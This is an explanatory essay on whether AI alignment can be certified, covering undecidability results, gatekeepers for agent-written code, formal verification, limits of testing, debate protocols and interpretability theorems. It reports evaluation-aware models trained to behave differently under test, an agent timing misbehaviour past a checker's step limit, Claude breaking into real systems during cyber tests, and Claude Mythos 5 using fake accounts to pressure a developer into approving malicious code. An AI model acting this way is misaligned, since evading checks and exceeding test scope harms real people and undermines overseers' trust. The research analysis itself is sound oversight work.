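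*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in February 2021, makes the general form of this point. It accepts the theorem but disputes the press's interpretation of it. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, the lack of a safety test for all programs does not rule out a proof about one program, and engineers can write programs that are easier to check. Against the added premise, the response argues that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It also warns that a system that is predictable in principle can still surprise everybody in practice.

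The suggestion about subroutines is less convincing today than the rest, because developers now sell agents built mainly to write and run programs. People can use such an agent safely without predicting everything it might do, but someone has to decide which of its programs may run.

### Building from parts with proofs

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and conclude that developers should stop trying to check arbitrary AIs. They propose starting with a few components proved to have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems with the property, although it leaves out many other good systems.

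Melo and colleagues most want a guarantee that the system halts. An ordinary feed-forward neural network already has this guarantee, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each input. Once a system is sure to halt, a filter can check its output. They assume a "judge", a function that takes an input and a proposed output and approves or rejects the output. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a harmless default instead. The whole system therefore never emits anything the judge would reject, whatever the network inside it has learned.

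That proof is correct but establishes very little, because it leaves all the difficulty in defining the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is the main difficulty in practice. A halting guarantee makes it decidable whether a system is aligned according to a given judge, but it does not make the system aligned.

A language model writes until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers cap the number of steps to guarantee that it stops. Agents run the model in an outer loop, which removes that guarantee. Also, a judge that approved each output separately has not approved their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

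### What a gatekeeper can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a decision that coding agents make necessary. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly, can read all the code and has no time limit. It must support every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

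A category of programs is "confirmable" if some procedure eventually answers "yes" for every program in it and never answers "yes" for a program outside it. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the category. Pérez-Acle proves the following about three simple rules.

| Rule | Can every violation be confirmed? | Can all compliance be confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
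| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program is enough to catch a violation of the first rule, and the number of steps until the safe opens serves as the certificate. Compliance cannot always be certified. The program "run T on I, then open the safe" complies only if T never halts on I, so a certificate of compliance would also certify that T never halts on I. If such certificates existed for every case where T never halts, one could run T on I while searching for a certificate, and either T would halt or the search would succeed. This would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

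No procedure can confirm every violation of the secrecy rule, or every case of compliance. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as a program that publishes the secret itself. But consider a program that publishes 0 if the secret is 0, and otherwise runs T first and publishes 0 only if T halts. If T never halts, the lack of output reveals the secret, but no finite observation can distinguish a program that will never publish from one that is slow. The third rule has the same problem, because a missing answer may still arrive, and a program that has answered every request so far may not answer the next one.

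A certificate can confirm that a program's visible behaviour belongs to a category only if a finite record is enough to establish this and nothing the program does later can change it. Pérez-Acle draws practical advice from this about which rules can be confirmed. A rule such as "publish a signed attestation before acting" can be, because the program complies by visibly doing something. Rules of the form "never" or "always eventually" cannot, because the program could still break them later.

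A program that looks harmless can be hard to certify. One of Pérez-Acle's programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. A proof of the conjecture would also prove the program safe, so this example doesn't show that a program can be impossible to certify.

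Any gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program misses at least one safe program. One such program searches for the gatekeeper's certificate of its safety and does something unsafe if it finds one. If the gatekeeper certified this program, the program would be unsafe. The gatekeeper therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is about as long as the gatekeeper's own code plus a fixed wrapper. Adding it to the approved list creates a new gatekeeper, which misses another safe program. This matters little, because nobody needs a program whose only function is to defeat its gatekeeper.

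### Time limits and cautious lists

A time limit makes all three rules decidable. If the question is only whether a program opens the safe within *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for *T* steps and see whether it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof adapts Turing's Contrary. A short program runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". The verdict is wrong if it leaves the program enough time to act within the limit, so a gatekeeper that is always right must take close to *T* steps on this program, although it may be quick on others.

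The same argument covers real computers, which are finite. A machine with 100 bits of memory, enough to store a dozen characters of text, has about $10^{30}$ possible states. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to go through them. On machines of a given size, some short program forces every infallible checker to do work on this scale. The checker also needs roughly as much memory as the machine it checks.

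These results leave a gatekeeper plenty to do, because it rarely has to be infallible in both directions. Let $P$ be the set of programs it may permit and $O$ the smaller set it is obliged to permit. It needs only a checkable set $A$ with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

If every safe program must be accepted, then $O = P$ and the impossibility result applies again. If the gatekeeper may refuse some safe programs, a suitable $A$ often exists. Pérez-Acle points to eBPF, the mechanism by which the Linux kernel accepts small extension programs. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe. Another option is to skip prediction and intercept the forbidden operation when the program attempts it.

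Cautious checking excludes some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this effect on small finite models where exact answers are available. The crudest list includes a model only if the forbidden operation occurs nowhere in it. It included no unsafe models, but it included 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states and only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Better checkers would exclude fewer safe models.

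### Random programs and hostile ones

To find out how often the obstruction matters, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those misbehaved within a few steps. The table shows how many of the unsafe 24-instruction programs a simple test missed.

| Steps before the test gives up | Unsafe 24-instruction programs it wrongly permitted |
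|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

With 64 steps the test missed two programs in the entire sample, and with 128 or more it missed none.

Pérez-Acle got the opposite result when testing eight gatekeepers, each against a program written to contradict it, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the limit, were wrong every time.

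Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. The figures support this for random programs, but the error counts leave out programs whose true behaviour the analysis could not settle, and those are the most likely to be hard. Random strings of instructions are also a poor model of what an AI agent writes. An agent trying to get past the gatekeeper can read about the 128-step test and write a program that waits until step 129 to misbehave. A gatekeeper that requires proof does not have this weakness, since a hostile program can only make it refuse approval.

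One type of error did not become less common as the secrecy test ran longer. At every limit from 64 steps up, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on their length. In the cases Pérez-Acle traced, the program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was always longer at the cut-off. The error is partly due to the test's design, since comparing only the part that both outputs have reached would clear these programs. However, that comparison would also clear a program that leaks the secret by ceasing to publish.

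### Neural networks and finite hardware

A neural network that computes one answer and stops poses no halting problem. If the input has *L* bits, a checker could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs, as Melo and colleagues note. But even a small black-and-white photograph of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about $10^{1888}$ possible inputs.

More sophisticated methods use the network's structure. Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged (the unit is "on") and turn negative ones into zero (the unit is "off"). Once a checker has fixed which units are on and which are off, the rest is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks a simple rule. But the number of patterns can double with every unit. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.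 A violation is therefore easy to confirm once found, but an algorithm that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

This result concerns the worst case, and it implies infeasibility only if P differs from NP. In the same work, Katz and colleagues checked properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, but the solver could discard most of them without checking them individually. The largest language models have vastly more units, and the properties that can feasibly be checked are simple, such as "for inputs in this range, the output stays below that value".

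Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the limits on certifying safety remain even when machines are finite, and criticises Melo and colleagues for relying on finiteness. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware, but concedes that the question is decidable for any one finite machine.

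The concession matters more than the theorem. "All finite machines" sets no upper limit on memory. Since a program that halts uses only a finite amount of memory, asking whether it halts on *some* finite machine is the same as the halting problem. If an operator caps the memory at any size, the question becomes decidable, though answering it may take impractically long.

Gumbau Mezquita also states that, if P differs from PSPACE (the problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory), some safety specifications have no sub-exponential checking procedure. That does not follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. Many running times lie between polynomial and exponential, including that of the number field sieve, a standard method for factoring large numbers.

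The paper's claim about self-modifying systems has a more serious fault. The paper correctly uses Rice's theorem to show that, for certain kinds of modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the change preserves its safety status. It then adds a corollary that this holds even when the system is known to be safe beforehand, but its own example refutes the corollary. In that example, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and the modification keeps the answer to input 0 and deletes all the others. The modified system is always unsafe, so when the original is known to be safe, an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The original problem was undecidable because the system's initial safety status was unknown, and the corollary assumes it is known.

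The main conclusion, that only a system that has stopped changing can stay certified, depends on that corollary. A fixed external checker could accept a modification only if it came with a valid proof of safety. The checker would refuse some safe changes, but the system could keep changing indefinitely.

### What verification has achieved

Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification, which means proving that software meets a precise specification, as available only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs". That understated what it could do, even in 2016. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates one of its first major successes, a realistic optimising compiler for C called CompCert, to 2005. The real obstacle was labour, as verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years.

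AI has now removed much of that labour. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and sometimes had to fix the code before the proof could succeed. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software with huge numbers of generated inputs, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026).

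Nobody has to read the 180 million lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that AI suits this work because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again, so it does not matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense.

The result is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. Claude could fail on a library, or change the code until a proof was possible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs will exit normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V chip and Linux system. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not replace the proofs. But the proofs do not cover other ways of calling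 the libraries, or show that the libraries compute the right answers.

Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a type of chip that is far more common and harder to model. Because the proof is about the finished machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

Every such proof rests on a premise that it applies to the system in question. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists a property, a model, assumptions, and a match between the model and the deployed system as the things a proof depends on. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) illustrates the last item. In 105 million test runs, the verified code had no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs in places the proofs did not cover, one of them in the runtime software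 the program relied on.

### Nothing to check against

As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Specifying that a program must not crash is manageable, because engineers can define a crash exactly in terms of what the processor does.

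Nobody has a definition of that kind for "aligned", and the theorems about safety assume one rather than provide it. Alfonseca and colleagues give their machine an explicit operation that harms humans, Melo and colleagues start from a judge, and Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Real systems have no such operation, because the same instruction sends a doctor's advice and a fraudster's message, and which of them is harmful depends on the reader and the facts. It is difficult to infer one person's values and to combine many people's values, which helps explain why nobody has written the specification but does not prove that it is impossible.

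Developers can feasibly prove that a program meets a narrower specification, such as that an agent's program never writes outside one folder or that no message leaves the machine without a recorded approval. Such a proof would not show whether the files in the folder are any good or whether the person approving the message understood it. For questions like those, developers have to rely on testing, which covers only finitely many cases, and on attempts to understand what the network computes.

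## Can testing or questioning a model show that it is safe?

Suppose a model passes all 3,000 of its tests, and its developer drew those tests independently and at random from the situations in which the model will be used. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing them all is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.1 per cent, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. Over a billion uses, this still allows up to a million failures. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion uses, at the same confidence, would take about three billion tests with no failures.

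The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. It does not cover kinds of input the developer never sampled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained a fourth incident. The first scan's large size did not help find this incident, because it included no transcripts from that set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

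### Agarwal's two barriers

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure can certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. Agarwal asks for three things:

- **Soundness:** the procedure never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system, for all possible inputs.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

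The "semantic barrier" is that no sound and complete procedure can be tractable. Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness result implies this for ordinary neural networks, assuming P ≠ NP, and Rice's theorem implies it for architectures that can run any program. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models have limited context and numerical precision, so only the NP-completeness result applies to them.

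The "statistical barrier" is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. A tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, two systems exist that answer identically on the set but have different alignment scores. The procedure has to give both the same verdict, so it is either unsound because it certifies a misaligned system or incomplete because it rejects an aligned one.

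Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if $x$ is above a threshold $\theta$. The system counts as aligned if it answers 1 on at least 95 per cent of the range, so $\theta$ must be at most 0.05. A system with threshold 0.04 is aligned and one with threshold 0.06 is not, but their answers differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries no input there cannot tell them apart.

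Agarwal defines a checker as something that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes the checker can only try inputs. A checker could also read the network's weights, $\theta$, and draw conclusions about infinitely many inputs at once, as existing solvers do for small networks. Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain if P equalled NP. This is wrong for a checker that reads weights, because a fast algorithm could then verify simple properties of ReLU networks over a whole continuous range of inputs without errors of either kind.

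The proof also has a smaller gap, because it requires one system on each side of the pass mark, but two systems with different scores may both be aligned. In the example, a checker given the pass mark needs only one input, $x=0.05$, to classify every system correctly except the one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's numerical bound avoids this problem by allowing the pass mark to fall in the worst place for whichever inputs the checker uses.

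Narrowing the claim fixes both faults. The conclusion follows if the checker can only try inputs and if, for any finite list of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same answers. The second assumption is plausible for language models, since a network could behave well on any given million prompts and badly on another prompt. This result is sound for certification by testing alone, but it does not answer Agarwal's opening question of whether anyone could know, even in principle, that an AI system is aligned.

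Agarwal's experiment has a similar limitation. A quick method for bounding a network's output certified a small network on 49 per cent of the region of interest, but was inconclusive from 64 per cent upwards. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the theorem, but it shows a weakness of the quick method, because an exact check would be easy. The network had only two inputs and 32 ReLU units, which divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece.

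The more useful part of the paper is its account of what remains when a developer gives up one of the three requirements.

| Given up | What remains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact proofs about small networks | Running time can grow exponentially |
| Completeness | Proofs that cover a bounded set of inputs | Real inputs may fall outside the set |
| Soundness | A limit on the probability of certifying a misaligned system | Nobody has a true measure of alignment to calibrate it against |

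The 3,000 clean tests and nearly all current safety evaluations belong in the last row. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which requirement the claim relaxes, which inputs and error rate it covers, and what it leaves out. Developers can also screen a model's inputs and outputs while it runs, but researchers have proved that such filters have computational limits too.

### Different models with the same test results

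Random sampling gives a developer a numerical estimate of how a model behaves on familiar inputs, but that estimate can mislead if the model can tell a test from real use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. Three different agents can pass every test. One always avoids the lava. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and otherwise risks a shortcut.

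Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tests cover finitely many interactions, that models may react to cues associated with testing, and that two models exist which behave identically throughout the tests but differently elsewhere. It follows that no result from those tests can show which of the two models the evaluator has.

Once we grant that such a pair exists, the conclusion is little more than a restatement of that assumption. The proof does not need the premise about cues, because it holds equally for a model that never notices a test and merely behaves badly in a situation nobody tried. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit on what behaviour can prove, and does not claim that testing is useless.

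To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, comply when a prompt explicitly signals an evaluation and behave differently when the prompt only implies one. Santos-Grueiro trained in this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often training produces it by accident.

Cues matter more in another of the paper's results. Suppose a model's behaviour can depend on whether it is in a test only through what it observes. Let $V$ be the largest difference, for any kind of behaviour, between its probability in tests and its probability in use. Then

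$$V \le \sqrt{2I},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the model's observations and its situation, a measure of how much the observations give away. If the only cue is right 55 per cent of the time, $I$ is about 0.005 and $V$ is at most 0.1. Something the model never does in tests could then happen in up to 10 per cent of uses. Lowering that to 0.1 per cent would require a cue that is right no more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

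This gives developers a goal, which is to build tests that a model can barely distinguish from real work. But it limits only how often behaviour differs, not how much harm the difference does. A model that waits for a signal found in one conversation in a million would hardly affect $V$.

A dispute from October 2026 has the same structure. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious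 code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. The models would do well on the test in either case, so repeating it cannot show which explanation is right. The nine bad runs, however, are direct evidence that Mythos 5 can act this way.

### Evidence from inside the model and from training

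The theorem covers only a model's behavior, so it does not rule out other kinds of evidence, such as any internal differences between two models that behave alike. Santos-Grueiro accepts this but notes that nobody knows how to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial habit.

Knowledge of how a model was trained can help in a different way. Suppose a developer believes from past experience that a trustworthy model is 99 times as likely as one that behaves well only in tests. Both would pass, so the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million clean tests. The developer's confidence in the model is therefore only as justified as the reasons for the original estimate, which did not come from testing this model.

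Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on this kind of reasoning. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the details of the training it actually used, and an assessment of the finished models. Anthropic judges that each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't all miss the same problem. That could happen if models recognise evaluations, because the good record of earlier models also comes partly from evaluations. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

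### Debate before a human judge

Testing is also difficult when the work is too complex for a person to evaluate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs debate the answer before a human judge. Suppose one AI submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to check whether the versions match.

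Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle very complex problems this way if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by splitting a false argument into parts so that both sides know it contains an error but neither can find it. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020 in work with Christiano.

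For example, let $x$ be the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that $x$ is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime, divides the candidate factors into ten ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. When the honest debater challenges one range, the dishonest debater divides it into ten more. To win reliably, the honest debater would have to factor $x$. Otherwise it would have to guess the right range in each of about 300 rounds, with about a one in ten chance each time. A judge could run the quick test in this case, but many questions have no such test.

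Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the flaw. An earlier protocol had avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the entire argument, which is often impractically long. In the new one:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
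3. The prover picks a subclaim and asserts that its probability is too high or too low, then splits that subclaim in turn.
4. This continues until the subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly named the direction of that error. With the ten ranges, the estimator can answer that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each subclaim is then 90 per cent likely to be true, although the whole argument is certainly false. The prover cannot factor $x$ either, so it will probably pick a range without a factor, where the estimate is off by only a tenth. If the estimator repeats the tactic in another round, the error falls to about a hundredth.

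Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, that keeps the prover's average reward low unless the prover usually answers correctly. This guarantee against false arguments holds however the prover splits the question into subquestions. An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subquestion it raises and its argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

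Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof with 100 essential steps has a $\rho$ of 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can make it certain that at least one step fails. The protocol rejects true arguments that are too delicate, since it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematical subclaims instead.

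The result only partly removes the obstacle. The bound on the estimator's computing power contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. Yet the protocol saves the most work when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$, so it is most useful for arguments with many subclaims. The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

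Even when training succeeds, the prover is guaranteed only to answer most questions correctly on average over a given set. Like a run of clean tests, this guarantee leaves room for rare failures and does not cover unfamiliar questions. The proof assumes that the human's final judgement is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem. An earlier version of their main theorem defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities, and three of them found and fixed the error before the revision of July 2026.

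### How evaluators judge risk in practice

Without a certificate, developers and outside evaluators have to weigh incomplete evidence. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the argument behind that rating for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

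They describe the review as relatively lightweight. METR took it on before Anthropic published an update on its work with independent evaluators, and the three reviewers did not have the level of access the update describes. A review like this can test whether an argument is coherent, but not whether the underlying records support it.

Anthropic's case rests partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Supporting that claim requires measuring reliably what the models can do, and measuring again whenever a stronger model arrives. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from them. It judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on the general trend and information from Anthropic. In November,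 with much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check the judgement calls.

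## Can people understand what a neural network computes?

Developers can examine a model's internals, which may differ even between models that pass the same tests. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights fixed in training to combine the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. A developer can read every weight and activation, but a large model has billions of them and none is labeled. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to turn these numbers into statements people can use. Some estimate how much each part of the input affected an output. Others try to identify what an activation represents, or to find a circuit, a small part of the network that does a particular job. The most ambitious aim is to recover the whole algorithm that training produced.

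### How much "100% accurate" demands

Yampolskiy (2019) makes two claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* about superintelligent systems that work in new and unrestricted domains. The first is that some of their decisions have no explanation that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. The second is that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. Yampolskiy accepts that simple systems, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, are explainable.

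Yampolskiy's example is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. Listing all hundred with their weights would not help anyone. Naming only the top two would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

An explanation that leaves facts out is inaccurate only if those facts could reverse what it asserts. Suppose a simple system adds up points for 100 facts about an applicant and approves any total above 10. One applicant's income and savings earn 60 points, and the other 98 facts can take away at most 40. It is then true that "her income and savings were enough, whatever else was on the form." If they had earned only 30 points, the same sentence would be false. In a neural network the facts interact, so it is harder to establish a limit on how much the omitted ones could matter, and some decisions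 may have no short explanation of this kind.

Yampolskiy supports the first claim with a counting argument. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits but only $2^N-1$ shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a compressed copy of the model and its data, some decisions have no short explanation. But this is a worst-case result about arbitrary strings, and it does not show that any decision of a trained network is incompressible. An explanation also does not have to reproduce the whole model, since Yampolskiy asks only that it keep the information relevant to the decision.

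Another argument rests on a confusion between why a system gave an answer and whether the answer was right. In this argument, decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. Gödel showed that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given formal system, so some decisions would have no explanation. But a record of the computation always proves that the program gave that answer, however long the record is. There may be no proof that the answer was the best one, in which case the AI did not have one either.

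The argument from human limits is informal and more plausible. People have small working memories, and an explanation might need more steps or stranger concepts than anyone can hold in mind. But people can use reasoning they can't follow if a checker they trust has verified it, as with the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote about open-source libraries. This kind of checking requires a precise statement of what to check.

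In the conclusion, Yampolskiy drops the qualifier "some decisions" and writes that a "non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable". But the paper contains a counterexample, in which a chess program explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. The explanation is accurate, and a strong player can follow it.

Safety questions often don't require a complete explanation of a model's decision. An auditor may want to know only whether the model was treating its situation as a test, or whether it used an applicant's ethnicity. A partial explanation answers such a question if what it omits could not change the answer. Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced AI could tailor a false explanation to its listener, which is a reason to measure the network instead of relying on the AI's own account.

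### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of reference cases, called the baseline.
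- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both. People use them to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measured result.

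Suppose a loan model uses only income, and gives a score of 0.2 to the baseline applicant, who has no income, and 0.7 to an applicant who earns 50,000. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference between these scores, 0.5. The model's score might keep rising with income, or it might peak at 45,000 and already be falling at 50,000. The attribution is 0.5 in both cases, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether earning more would raise the score.

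The general proof works in the same way. Choose any behaviour near the applicant, then bend the model somewhere else, where the baseline has some weight, until the attribution takes any value you like. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant can therefore have the same attribution. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability with which a test detects a behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity the lowest probability with which it clears a model that has the rival behaviour. For every test that uses only the attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

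$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

These methods do no better than tossing a coin. The theorem assumes a baseline that reaches beyond the neighbourhood in question and a class of models flexible enough to represent nonlinear functions, which includes ordinary neural networks. It does not hold for linear models, where these methods give the right answer.

This is again a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took the models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ with the sign of the slope there. They state that the two disagree in more than a quarter of models whenever the baseline average of $X^n$ lies between ½ and 1. This is correct if the baseline also averages zero, but not in general. With $n=2$ and a baseline split evenly between 0.8 and −0.8, the signs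 disagree for about 31 per cent of models. With the whole baseline at 0.8, which also meets the stated condition, they disagree for about 2 per cent. The error does not affect the main theorem, but it shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

The experiments are better evidence about practice. On five tabular datasets and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test of whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the model's output, and of whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input being explained sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they were also close to guessing on images.

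Some tests do work. The gradient, the slope of the output at a given point, reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording the model's output. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which ten pixels affect the output, with no false alarms. This guarantee assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, since otherwise the queries could miss a narrow spike. The number of queries needed also grows exponentially with the number of features, so twenty pixels would take roughly 200 million.

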